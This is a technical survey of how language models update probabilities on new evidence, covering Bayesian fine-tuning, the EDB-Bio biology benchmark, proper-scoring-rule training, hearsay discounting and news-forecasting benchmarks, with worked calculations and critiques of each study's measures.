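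These are old models, and the design limits what the results show about belief revision. Each confidence figure refers to the answer the model gave each time. If a misleading passage makes the model change its answer, the two figures are probabilities of different claims, and Bayes' rule doesn't connect them. Li and colleagues used their coin to run a cleaner test of how models handle source reliability. A source reports the probability of heads, and the prompt states how often that source has been right. An ideal observer would discount a poor source from the start and drop its report once the flips contradicted it. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3-32B did both.

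### Training a model to update like a Bayesian

Training can bring a model closer to Bayes' rule when prompting falls short. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, developed a training method using a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user gives each feature a fixed weight that the assistant can't see. The assistant has to infer these preferences from the user's choices. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training tend to fall back on simple assumptions, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

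To remedy this, Qiu and colleagues trained the model on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, a small program that does the calculation exactly, rather than on the flights that users really chose. Some of those recommendations are wrong, particularly in the early rounds when there is little to go on, but they are always the best guess from the information available. A user's actual choice depends partly on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred, so a model trained on those choices has to predict things that its input doesn't determine.

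*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines what the two kinds of training do inside a model, mainly using Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters. The model trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant in 84% of cases, and the model trained on true choices in 69%, where guessing would give 33%. This comparison favors the model that learned from the assistant, so the models' mistakes are more informative. When the Bayesian-trained model erred, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. For the other model the figures were 48% and 26%, so its mistakes depended less on how close the options were.

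Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the models encoded beliefs about the user by fitting probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activations. They could decode beliefs about the user's hidden preferences from both trained models, more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. They then overwrote these beliefs, for example by blending in the activations typical of a user who dislikes long flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77. The other scored 0.52, close to chance, so its encoded beliefs seem to have had little effect on its recommendations.

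In the last step, they used the decoded beliefs to calculate the expected value of each flight and picked the best one. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant by 9 points, to 78%, for the model trained on true choices, but by only 2 points, to 86%, for the Bayesian-trained model. The Bayesian-trained model was already making nearly full use of its beliefs, and its remaining errors came from the decoded beliefs. Some of those errors may be due to the probes, which can miss information spread over many positions in the text.

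Tsvilodub and colleagues think that more or better training of the same kind might close the rest of the gap on this task. But such training can't correct errors in the ideal assistant that the model learns to copy. The ideal assistant assumes that users weigh the same four features in a consistent way. If a traveller breaks that assumption by avoiding one airline, the assistant will attribute the traveller's choices to price or departure time, and assign that explanation a steadily higher probability. A model that copied the assistant perfectly would do the same. Training on scoring rules, which rewards forecasts for being close to what happened, targets this kind of error more directly.

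A reasoner can update coherently and still be inaccurate, and whether more evidence corrects the error depends on whether it lies in the prior or in the likelihoods. Suppose two reviewers both update correctly on a check with a likelihood ratio of 4, but one starts at 0.20 and the other at 0.60. After five independent warnings from the check, both are above 0.99, because enough evidence outweighs a bad prior when the likelihoods are sound. If the check is in fact worthless but both reviewers believe its ratio is 4, the same five warnings make them just as confident without justification, even though their updates are as coherent as before.

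## Experimental results in biology

Published experiments don't come with a likelihood ratio, so readers have to judge how strong the evidence is. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called EDB-Bio to test how well language models make this judgment. A model receives a biological hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments, then states the probability that one further experiment, whose result it can't see, will support the hypothesis. Biologists have already run that experiment, so each probability can be compared with a real outcome.

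The hypotheses come from three public datasets. Two cover cell lines, populations of cells that laboratories keep growing for research.

| Source | Hypothesis | Result that supports it | Positive results in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M | A drug raises (or lowers) the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line | A statistically significant rise of over 41% (or fall of over 29%) | About 9% |
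| DepMap | A cancer cell line needs a gene in order to grow | Disabling the gene harms growth at least half as much as disabling a typical essential gene | 9.7% |
| GWAS Catalog | A genetic variant raises (or lowers) a trait | An association in the stated direction with p below 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Most entries |

Igoe and colleagues selected the cases so that half of the hypotheses in each domain were true. Always answering 0.50 gives a Brier score of 0.25. The main test had 2,000 cases per domain. To study revision, the researchers took 256 of those cases per domain and asked the model for a probability after every number of results from 0 to 16. Each request was a separate prompt, so the model never saw its earlier answers.

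In one case, the hypothesis is that belumosudil, a drug for chronic graft-versus-host disease, lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. The prompt gives seven earlier results. In two of them, the same drug raised the gene's activity in other cell lines, by 78% and 11%. The other five involve different drugs and show no significant change. One model rated an increase as more likely than a decrease and assigned the hypothesis a probability of 0.20. The experiment's result, which was hidden from the model, was a 47% increase, so the hypothesis was false.

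The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters. They ran Qwen3 with and without written reasoning before the answer ("thinking" and "non-thinking"). They also trained three versions of Qwen3 on the task and named them Ibis0. Two of these state a probability in text, one with thinking and one without. The third, the classifier, has a numerical output in place of the part that writes text.

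### Weight of evidence in decibans

Igoe and colleagues report weights of evidence in decibans (dB). Turing's wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (published in 2015) defines one deciban as the evidence that multiplies the odds by 10^(1/10), or about 1.26. The weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 4 corresponds to 6.0 dB and a ratio of 10 to 10 dB.

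Turing's example is a man who may have died of heart failure. The prior odds are one to four, or −6.0 dB. He died in bed (4.3 dB), his father died of heart failure (3.8 dB) and his bedroom was on the ground floor (10 dB). If these facts are independent, the total is about 12.1 dB, or odds of 16 to 1.

Because the true likelihood ratio of a result in EDB-Bio is unknown, the researchers measure how much weight a model gave the result by the change in the model's log-odds when it is added to the prompt. The sum of all 16 changes is the model's cumulative movement, which is positive if it is towards the correct answer. Average cumulative movement ranged from +1.39 dB for Claude Opus 5 to +4.37 dB for non-thinking Qwen3. These movements would raise a probability of 0.50 to about 0.58 and 0.73, respectively.

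Non-thinking Qwen3 moved more towards the truth on average, but it also had the worst Brier score, 0.334. An average in decibans can hide very bad forecasts. Suppose a model starts at 0.50 in two cases, then moves 20 dB towards the truth in one and 10 dB away from it in the other. Its average movement is +5 dB, but it now gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.09. Its Brier score is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by not moving.

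### Comparing the size of updates with outcomes

If a model's updates are the right size, they should predict how often hypotheses turn out to be true. Among updates that start from about the same probability, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be four times as high after an update of +6 dB as after an update of about zero.

Igoe and colleagues sort each model's updates into five groups by size and compare each group with the one closest to zero, within bands of similar starting probability. For each group, let x be the average update and ψ the ratio by which the odds of a true hypothesis differ, both in decibans and both relative to the near-zero group. The slope of the best line through the origin is then

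slope = Σ xψ / Σ x².

A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, a slope below 1 means they are too large, and a slope above 1 means they are too small. Suppose 50% of hypotheses are true after updates near zero and 60% are true after updates of +6 dB. The odds rise from 1 to 1.5, an increase of 1.8 dB, so the slope is about 0.3 and the model's updates are more than three times as large as they should be.

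The EDB-Bio slope adapts a test from economics that checks whether a forecaster's latest revision predicts the remaining error. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues used it in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020) to show that individual forecasters typically over-react to news while the consensus forecast under-reacts. A single slope can also combine under-reaction and over-reaction. In *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022), a study of sales forecasts, forecasters under-reacted when their revisions were small or moderate but over-reacted to exceptionally bad news. The EDB-Bio slope could hide a similar mixture because large updates affect it most.

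Every model in EDB-Bio had a slope below 1. Non-thinking Qwen3 had the lowest slope, 0.13, which means its updates were about eight times too large. Non-thinking Ibis0 had the highest, 0.89, and was the only model whose 95% interval included 1. The Ibis0 classifier had a slope of 0.41, and thinking Ibis0 fell between the classifier and non-thinking Ibis0. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and thinking Qwen3 had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89.

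Noise exaggerates the over-reaction of every model here except the classifier, because each stated probability is a single random sample and an update is the difference between two of them. According to *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), noise with variance σ² in each stated belief adds 2σ² to a related measure, the average squared movement at each step. This extra movement is unrelated to the outcome, so it flattens the slope, as measurement error may have done in the results of Imran and colleagues. By the standard formula for this distortion, noise would have to make up about 87% of the variance in Qwen3's updates to turn a true slope of 1 into 0.13. Averaging several answers at each step would show how much of the over-reaction is real, but the researchers drew only one answer each time.

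The classifier is the clearest case of over-reaction in the experiment. It always gives the same output for the same prompt, so noise can't explain its slope of 0.41. The slope calculation leaves out updates of exactly zero, which made up 68% of non-thinking Ibis0's updates, so that model's slope of 0.89 describes only the third or so of results that changed its answer.

### Low probabilities and large updates

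Igoe and colleagues also describe the untrained models as underconfident, by which they mean that the models' probabilities are too low, although the word often refers to probabilities that are too close to 0.50. A model can be underconfident in this sense and still over-react, because over-reaction concerns how much its probabilities change rather than how high they are.

Suppose a model starts at 0.10 when the correct prior is 0.50, and then receives evidence that should raise its odds by 2 dB. The correct posterior is 0.61. If the model instead moves by 6 dB, three times as far as it should, it still reaches only 0.31. A smaller update would correct the over-reaction but leave the model even further from 0.61.

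The low starting level may be a reasonable assumption about biology. Only about one in ten measurements in the Tahoe and DepMap source data is positive, and the standard prompt didn't tell the models that half of the test hypotheses were true. A forecaster who always says 0.10 would score 0.41 on balanced cases. Claude Opus 5's results fit this explanation, since it did worse than a constant 0.50 on Tahoe (0.338) and DepMap (0.292) but better on GWAS (0.202), where most source entries are positive. Qwen3's results don't fit, because it scored worse on GWAS than on DepMap both with and without thinking.

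The researchers tried to correct the prior by instructing the models to start from a probability of 0.50. This improved calibration modestly but made the models worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones. The instruction should have helped much more if a wrong prior had been the only problem.

Platt scaling, a statistical correction, did better. It multiplies a model's log-odds by one constant and adds another. This can shift all of the model's probabilities and stretch or compress them, but it hardly affects their ranking. Igoe and colleagues fitted the two constants on half of the cases in each domain and applied them to the other half. The table also gives each model's AUROC, the chance that it assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true hypothesis than to a false one.

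| Model | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, non-thinking | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, thinking | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, non-thinking | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 |

All four untrained models did worse than a constant prediction of 0.50 before the correction and better afterwards. Their probabilities contained useful information about which hypotheses were true but were on the wrong scale. The correction requires cases with known outcomes from the same domain, so it can't be used for a new kind of experiment.

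### Order, conflicting results and relevance

The order in which independent results appear in a prompt shouldn't affect the final probability. To test whether it does, Igoe and colleagues placed one strong supporting result in the first, fourth, seventh or tenth position among nine uninformative ones. They compared the model's log-odds when the strong result came first with its average log-odds across the three later positions.

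A second test measured how models combine conflicting results. The researchers made an opposite version of a supporting result, for example by changing a rise in gene activity to an equally large fall. They showed the model each result alone and then both together. If the supporting result adds 6 dB and the opposing one subtracts 4 dB, the pair should add 2 dB. The last column of the table shows how far the models departed from the sum of the two separate effects, for Tahoe and DepMap only. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

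| Model | Extra effect of coming first (dB) | Departure from the sum (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 classifier | +1.01 (0.82 to 1.22) | 4.16 (3.76 to 4.55) |
| Qwen3, non-thinking | +0.69 (0.21 to 1.18) | 7.54 (6.03 to 9.04) |
| Qwen3, thinking | +0.20 (0.11 to 0.30) | 2.87 (2.58 to 3.16) |
| Ibis0, non-thinking | +0.18 (0.10 to 0.26) | 0.94 (0.75 to 1.13) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 (−0.29 to 0.23) | 0.26 (0.01 to 0.75) |
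| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 (−0.37 to −0.18) | 1.55 (1.27 to 1.85) |
| Ibis0, thinking | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.21) | 0.98 (0.80 to 1.15) |

The order effects are small. The largest, 1.01 dB, would change a probability of 0.50 to 0.56. Four models gave more weight to a result when it came first, two gave it less, and GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect. Adding written reasoning lowered the effect by about 0.5 dB in both Qwen3 and Ibis0, though the estimate for Qwen3 is imprecise.

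Some models depart much further from the sum. A discrepancy of 7.54 dB is enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.85. But adding the weights is correct only if the two results are independent given whether the hypothesis is true. Here, the opposing result comes from the same drug and cell line as the supporting one, with only the outcome reversed. Someone who saw both might reasonably suspect a faulty experiment and discount them, so a small departure from the sum isn't necessarily a mistake.

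Biologists also ranked the types of evidence in each domain by relevance. For Tahoe, the most relevant type was the same drug in a different cell line, followed by a drug with the same mechanism, a different drug in the same cell line, a summary of the drug's effects across all genes, and an unrelated experiment. On average, every model correctly raised its probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after opposing ones, and barely changed them after inconclusive ones. The models were much worse at reserving their largest updates for the most relevant results. Among the trained models, non-thinking Ibis0 followed the biologists' ranking most closely, but its rank correlation between relevance and update size was only 0.22 for Tahoe, 0.37 for DepMap and 0.18 for GWAS. The classifier's correlations were 0.09, 0.19 and 0.09.

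Several models differed from the experts in some of the same ways. On Tahoe, every model gave too little weight to drugs with the same mechanism, and the untrained models gave too much to the summaries across all genes. On GWAS, every model gave too much weight to the same variant's effects on other traits, relative to the effects of other variants in the same gene on the trait in question.

These look like shared biases, but they may partly reflect flaws in the ranking, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. In the belumosudil case, the prompt describes the malaria drug artesunate as having the same mechanism, but only because the database lists both drugs under the broad heading "inhibitor/antagonist". The more specific entries give them different targets. A model is probably right to give such a result little weight.

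### Training on proper scoring rules

Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, so they can be used directly as training targets. Earlier work mostly applied them to a model's confidence in its own answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), for example, describes a method in which a model writes an answer with a confidence and is rewarded for both correctness and calibration. The Ibis0 models instead learn from the outcomes of experiments.

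For the two versions that write text, the reward is 1 − (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. During training, the model answers each prompt several times, and answers that score above the group's average become more likely while those below it become less likely. Suppose the hypothesis is true and two answers give probabilities of 0.40 and 0.70. Their rewards are 0.64 and 0.91, so training shifts the model towards 0.70. Over many cases, these shifts should bring the stated probability close to the one the evidence supports. The classifier is trained with another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, which is used to adjust its output directly instead of through sampled answers.

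Training improved the Brier score from 0.334 for non-thinking Qwen3 to 0.177 for the classifier. Platt scaling alone brought the untrained model to 0.232, so most of the gain came from correcting the scale of the probabilities. The rest came from distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones more accurately. Written reasoning helped before training but not afterwards, when the non-thinking version scored slightly better than the thinking one.

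The classifier made the best forecasts by Brier score, but it did not revise them best. It over-reacted to new evidence more than the other two Ibis0 models, was the most affected by the order of the evidence, and followed the experts' relevance ranking less closely than non-thinking Ibis0.

On GWAS, the evidence in the prompt contributes little to the classifier's score. The classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.729 before seeing any results, and seeing all 16 raised it by only 0.050. On DepMap, the average probability started near 0.50 and rose by 0.181. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high starting probability on GWAS to neighbouring genetic variants, which people tend to inherit together and which therefore have similar associations. They also found that 53% of the hidden GWAS results appeared as evidence somewhere in the training or validation data, compared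 with 10% for DepMap and 0.6% for Tahoe. Removing those cases changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorised results explain little of the overall gain.

Doing well on Tahoe did not require much knowledge of biology. A conventional statistical model trained only on the numbers in the results, without the names of drugs, genes or cell lines, had a Brier score of 0.221 (lower is better), compared with 0.206 for the classifier and 0.338 for Claude Opus 5.

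Training on forecasts of news events produced smaller gains. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions with known outcomes, comparing five proper scoring rules as rewards. On 965 new questions, the Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.165 with the Brier score as the reward, and to between 0.165 and 0.173 with the other four. Before training, the model had less to correct than Qwen3 did on EDB-Bio. It already scored better than the 0.204 it would have got by always giving a probability of 28.5%, roughly the share of events that happened.

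The five rules improved the model's forecasts in different ways. Turtel and colleagues estimate that the Brier reward mainly helped the model extract more information, while the logarithmic reward did more to reduce random variation in its forecasts. This difference could matter for revision, because less random variation between answers means less spurious change in the stated probability.

Igoe and colleagues also used the classifier to choose which experiment to look at next. For each candidate, another trained model simulated possible results, and the classifier's responses showed how much the experiment was expected to reduce uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, compared with 0.062 for the best model that named an experiment when asked. However, the researchers also used the classifier to measure these reductions, and a model that over-reacts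 to evidence becomes more certain than it should. When judged by the probability given to the correct answer, which is closer to the real goal, the method did only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5 to name an experiment.

### Performance in an unseen domain

Igoe and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to new material by training the classifier on two domains and testing it on the third. The last two columns show how much of the improvement from full training remained in calibration and in the ability to tell cases apart.

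| Unseen domain | Untrained Qwen3 (Brier) | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| DepMap | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| GWAS | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

The classifier kept much of its calibration but almost none of its improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. It clearly beat a constant forecast of 0.50 only on DepMap.

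Even the calibration may not carry over to ordinary research. Half of the hypotheses were true in every domain, so a model could learn to centre its probabilities on 0.50 and stay calibrated in the third domain without being able to interpret the evidence there. Igoe and colleagues accept that this balance may explain the transfer. In a field where one hypothesis in ten is true, probabilities centred on 0.50 would be far too high. A fairer test would give each domain a different share of true hypotheses and check whether the model's probabilities shift to match.

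## Single sentences and news reports

Igoe and colleagues could judge the size of a model's updates because every hypothesis in their benchmark had a known outcome. This is rarely possible with everyday information. Wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, and news of a water festival down the road makes rain less likely, but nobody can say by how many percentage points. Researchers can still test whether a model revises its probability in the right direction, or compare the size of its revisions with those of human forecasters.

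### One sentence for or against a claim

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) used a public dataset of picture captions to test whether a model's stated probability moves in the right direction after new evidence. Each item has a caption, a claim about the scene, and sentences that people wrote to make the claim more or less likely. Jhang selected 240 caption-claim pairs, each with one strengthening and one weakening sentence. The model first gave the probability of the claim from the caption alone. In a separate call that did not include its first answer, it received the caption again, followed by "Here is something else you learned" and the new sentence, and gave another probability.

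The main test covered 15 configurations of 13 models, because Jhang ran Qwen3-8B both locally and through an online service, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort. The two small models that ran locally answered all 240 pairs, and the others answered 120 of them. In one pair, the caption describes two college football players during a game, and the weakening sentence says the players are all 10 years old. Gemma-4-26B gave the claim about the scene a probability of 80% before reading that sentence and 0% after.

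The main measure is the average movement in the labelled direction. If a claim starts at 60%, rises to 80% after the strengthening sentence and falls to 30% after the weakening one, the movements are 20 and 30 points, which average 25. This average is half the distance between the two revised probabilities, so the starting value cancels out and noise in the first answer can't affect the measure.

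On average, every configuration's stated probabilities moved in the right direction, by between 16.1 points (Xing4.0-29B) and 28.9 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). The average shift was 25.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 22.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Responses to individual sentences were less reliable. In six configurations, including those of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, 5% to 9% of the sentences moved the probability the wrong way. In the other nine, 11% to 25% did. Some of these reversals are probably due to labeling errors. Jhang notes that when the dataset's makers had people check it, the checkers judged about 8.9% of the sentences labeled as weakening to be strengthening, so the best models reverse about as often as one would expect from errors in the labels.

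Other reversals come from a defensible reading of the scene. In one example, the caption describes someone playing a blue guitar, and the claim is about practising briefly before a concert. The added sentence, meant to strengthen the claim, puts the player on a stage. Qwen3.5-4B's stated probability fell from 95% to 10%, presumably because a person on a stage may already be performing.

In the two local models, 16% to 29% of the sentences didn't change the stated probability at all, compared with 7% to 15% in the five configurations that Jhang ran through command-line agent software. Models tend to give round numbers, so a small change disappears if both answers round to 80%. When Jhang repeated the same prompt, the local models' answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average, while those of GPT-6.1 Sol differed by 2.3.

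These results don't show whether the movements were too large or too small, because the labels give only a direction and nobody collected human probabilities for the same sentences. A movement of 25 points could be twice or half the size that a sentence justifies. Jhang makes no claim about size, and the results neither support nor contradict the over-reaction seen in biology.

### When "someone said" it

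In a second version of each prompt, Jhang replaced "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that". The average movement shrank by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. The exceptions were GPT-OSS-120B, where the reduction of 0.9 points was too small to distinguish from zero, and Qwen3.5-4B, which moved very slightly further. Jhang had decided in advance that differences below 5 points would matter little, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's reduction was clearly larger than that.

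Jhang reports results for strengthening and weakening sentences separately for seven configurations. The table shows how many points of average movement each configuration lost when the sentence was presented as hearsay, with the loss as a share of the original movement in brackets.

| Configuration | Lost on strengthening sentences | Lost on weakening sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (local) | 0.9 (6%) | 3.0 (14%) |
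| OLMo-2-7B | 9.7 (67%) | none |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6 (10%) | 8.2 (33%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.7 (10%) | 0.1 (1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.4 (6%) | 4.7 (25%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 1.4 (5%) | 6.8 (26%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 3.0 (11%) | 5.2 (18%) |

The models differed in when they discounted hearsay. OLMo-2 discounted it only when it supported the claim, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 discounted it mostly when it counted against the claim. Jhang looked at this breakdown only after seeing the results and didn't test it formally.

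Some discounting is clearly rational, and probability theory says how much. Let u be the probability that the new sentence is true before anyone says it, and u′ the probability after someone does. Let a be the probability of the claim if the sentence is true, and b the probability if it is false. If the report matters only because it makes the sentence more or less credible, then

change after hearsay = (u′ − u) × (a − b)

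change after learning the sentence for certain = (1 − u) × (a − b).

If hearsay raises the probability that a sentence is true from u to u′, a model should revise its probability for a related claim by (u′ − u)/(1 − u) of the amount it would if the sentence were known to be true. For example, if a stranger's word raises the sentence's probability from 0.20 to 0.80, the fraction is 0.75, so the revision should be a quarter smaller than it would be with certainty.

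It shrank by 11% to 37% across the 13 configurations. If u was typically 0.20, the models treated an anonymous remark as 70% to 91% likely to be true. That may be about right, since most casual remarks about a scene are honest, but the experiment did not record how often such remarks are accurate.

An implausible remark should be discounted more heavily, because its u′ stays low. The models seem to do this in extreme cases. When the new sentence said that a child with a backpack was running away from home, five models gave the original claim a probability of 0% to 5% if the prompt stated the new sentence as fact, and 60% to 85% if the prompt only reported that someone had said it.

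Discounting alone can't reverse the direction of a movement. The fraction falls to zero when the report is worthless, and it becomes negative only if hearing the sentence makes it less credible. Yet reversals became more common with hearsay in all seven configurations for which Jhang gives the figures, rising from 7.9% to 12.5% of sentences in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 16.3% to 22.1% in OLMo-2. After the hearsay about the 10-year-old football players, for example, Gemma-4-26B put the claim at 100%, up from 80%.

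Jhang offers two explanations. People sometimes say "someone said" to signal doubt, and a model that has learned this may take the phrase as evidence against the sentence, which pushes u′ below u. The model may also be reasoning about why anyone would say such a thing, so that the report affects the claim's probability in a way the formula leaves out.

Random variation is a third possibility. If a movement averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10 between pairs of calls, it will have the wrong sign about 16% of the time. If the average falls to 7.5 points, that rate rises to 23%, even though the model has only discounted the evidence. This could account for the whole rise in a model as noisy as OLMo-2. It is a less convincing explanation for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose answers barely vary between calls, but the increase there is only about 11 sentences out of 240. Repeating each hearsay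 prompt several times would show which reversals persist.

### Five estimates instead of one

When a prompt asks for a single probability, models' answers cluster near 0% and 100%, which makes revision hard to study. A claim that starts at 100% cannot rise, and its log-odds are infinite, so the weight of the next piece of evidence is undefined.

To reduce the crowding, Jhang asked the model for five estimates of the same probability and a weight for how likely it thought each one was, then took the weighted average. The second and third columns below give the share of answers at or below 5%, or at or above 95%. The last column gives the change in average movement, in points, compared with asking for one number.

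| Configuration | Near the ends, one estimate | Near the ends, five estimates | Change in movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (local) | 29.6% | 4.3% | −7.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | −13.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | −2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.4% | 4.2% | −2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 38.8% | 22.5% | −2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | −3.7 |

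Crowding fell in all 15 configurations, but most of them also responded less to the evidence. OLMo-2's response shrank by more than two thirds. Its answers that had previously stayed the same now moved, but often in the wrong direction, and its share of reversals rose from about 16% to 40%. The larger commercial models showed little or no drop in their response to the evidence.

Averaging explains part of the loss, because a few stray estimates pull the mean towards the middle. One caption shows an older woman at a computer, and the new sentence places her at a counter in an Apple store, where the computer is probably a display model. Before the sentence, Gemma-4-26B gave most weight to 75%. Afterwards it gave most weight to 15%, with smaller weights on 35% and 55% in case she had brought in her own laptop. Its highest-weighted estimate fell by 60 points and its weighted average fell by 17,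 but its unweighted average rose by 17. Depending on the measure, a researcher could report a strong response, a weak one or a reversal from the same two answers.

In 14 of the 15 configurations, the top-weighted estimate moved further than the weighted average, which moved further than the unweighted one. The exception was OLMo-2, whose weights usually didn't add up to 1, so it may not have processed the format correctly. The format seems to hinder small models. In a side experiment with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 30 pairs, asking for five numbers without weights restored most of the lost movement, but the numbers were much closer together. Asking for two to four sentences of reasoning before a single number worked best for separating strengthening sentences from weakening ones.

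An elicitation method that produces fewer extreme answers may therefore have improved a model's revisions, or it may only have made the model less responsive to evidence. The captions aren't enough to tell which, because they don't include a correct revision size to compare with.

### News and the human crowd

Yuan and colleagues compare the size of the models' revisions with changes in the combined forecast on Metaculus. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, drawn from 203 questions. The model first sees a question and its opening date, and rates the likelihood of the event from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 10 (almost certain). A second prompt gives the date, title and headline of a later news item and asks for the rating again. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three of them trained to reason before answering.

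They conclude that the models are conservative, meaning that they revise too little. Four results are meant to compare the models' revisions with the crowd's, using the ratings that the models stated:

| Measure | Result across the six models |
|---|---|
| Same direction as the crowd (up, down or still) | 22% to 35% of cases |
| Mean squared difference between the two changes | 0.023 to 0.027 |
| The same, for relative changes | 0.094 to 0.107 |
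| Increase in the squared gap between model and crowd | 0.021 to 0.024 |

These are poor results, but they don't show that the changes were too small. If the crowd moves up by 10 points, a model that doesn't move and a model that moves up by 20 both have a squared difference of 0.01. The version for relative changes has the same limitation.

The last measure adds little. Let e be the model's probability minus the crowd's before the news, and d the model's change minus the crowd's. The gap afterwards is e + d, so the squared gap grows by d² + 2ed. The average of d² is the mean squared difference already in the table. For every model it is slightly larger than the increase, so 2ed is small and negative on average. Such an increase could occur because the crowd's probability changed and the model's did not, or because the model's changed a lot and the crowd's did not. Jhang similarly objects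 that the main results never compare the size of the models' changes with the size of the human ones.

The direction scores also have problems, because the rating scale moves in steps of about 10 points while any change in the crowd's forecast counts as movement, however small. A model whose estimate rises from 0.51 to 0.54 has to give the same rating both times, and the benchmark counts this as a failure to respond to the news. A separate test used token probabilities and ignored changes below 5 points, but its direction scores were just as low.

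The comparison is also uneven because the crowd's change runs from the day the question opened to the day of the news item and may reflect months of events, whereas the model sees one headline. A perfect forecaster given only that headline would often move less than the crowd. To address this, Yuan and colleagues gave the three reasoning models every news item in the period. Agreement on direction fell from 35% to 32% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% in the 8-billion one, and both became more likely to move when the crowd had not, which is hard to describe as conservatism.

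A further complication is that the human forecasts in the comparison are not the raw ones. The benchmark converts the crowd's probability P into a confidence score,

h = 1/(1 + e^(−log₂(2P))),

which is 0.50 when P is 0.50 but only 0.73 when P is 1. A crowd that goes from 0.70 to 0.90 counts as having moved by 8 points. A model that made exactly the same 20-point revision would appear to have over-reacted by 12. In the upper half of the scale, this distortion works against the finding of conservatism, so correcting it might strengthen the case. The description also defines P as the probability of the outcome that turned out to be correct, while the model's number is the probability of "Yes". For questions that ended in "No", the two would move in opposite directions unless the researchers reversed one of them first.

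The best support for the claim comes from a simpler test, in which the models only classified whether a news item should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The two larger reasoning models leaned strongly towards "Still" (no change), while the smallest gave the answer "Up" too often. Agreement with the crowd improved, reaching almost 49% in the 8-billion-parameter model. These models seem unlikely to classify a headline as important, but many headlines are unimportant. A manual check of 20 items found 90% of them relevant to the question, but did not establish how many should have changed the forecast. A more direct test would compare the average size of the models' changes with the crowd's, on the same scale and over the same news.

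Larger models show another kind of caution, which concerns the final probability rather than the size of the revision. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares their forecasts with prediction markets for events that did happen. It finds that when the market probability is close to 1, models rarely go as high, even with the market's own data in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 was especially unlikely to do so, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market. A model at 0.85 when the market is at 0.97 may have started at 0.30 and moved further than the market did.

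### Biased levels and biased revisions

A model's probabilities can be consistently too high or too low without its revisions being wrong. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a tilt in the level. They wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday matters such as exams, new businesses and exercise routines, none with a known answer. For each one they asked for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, the probability of the matching bad outcome. The two should add up to 100%. The amount by which they exceed it is the Skew:

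Skew = P(good) + P(bad) − 100.

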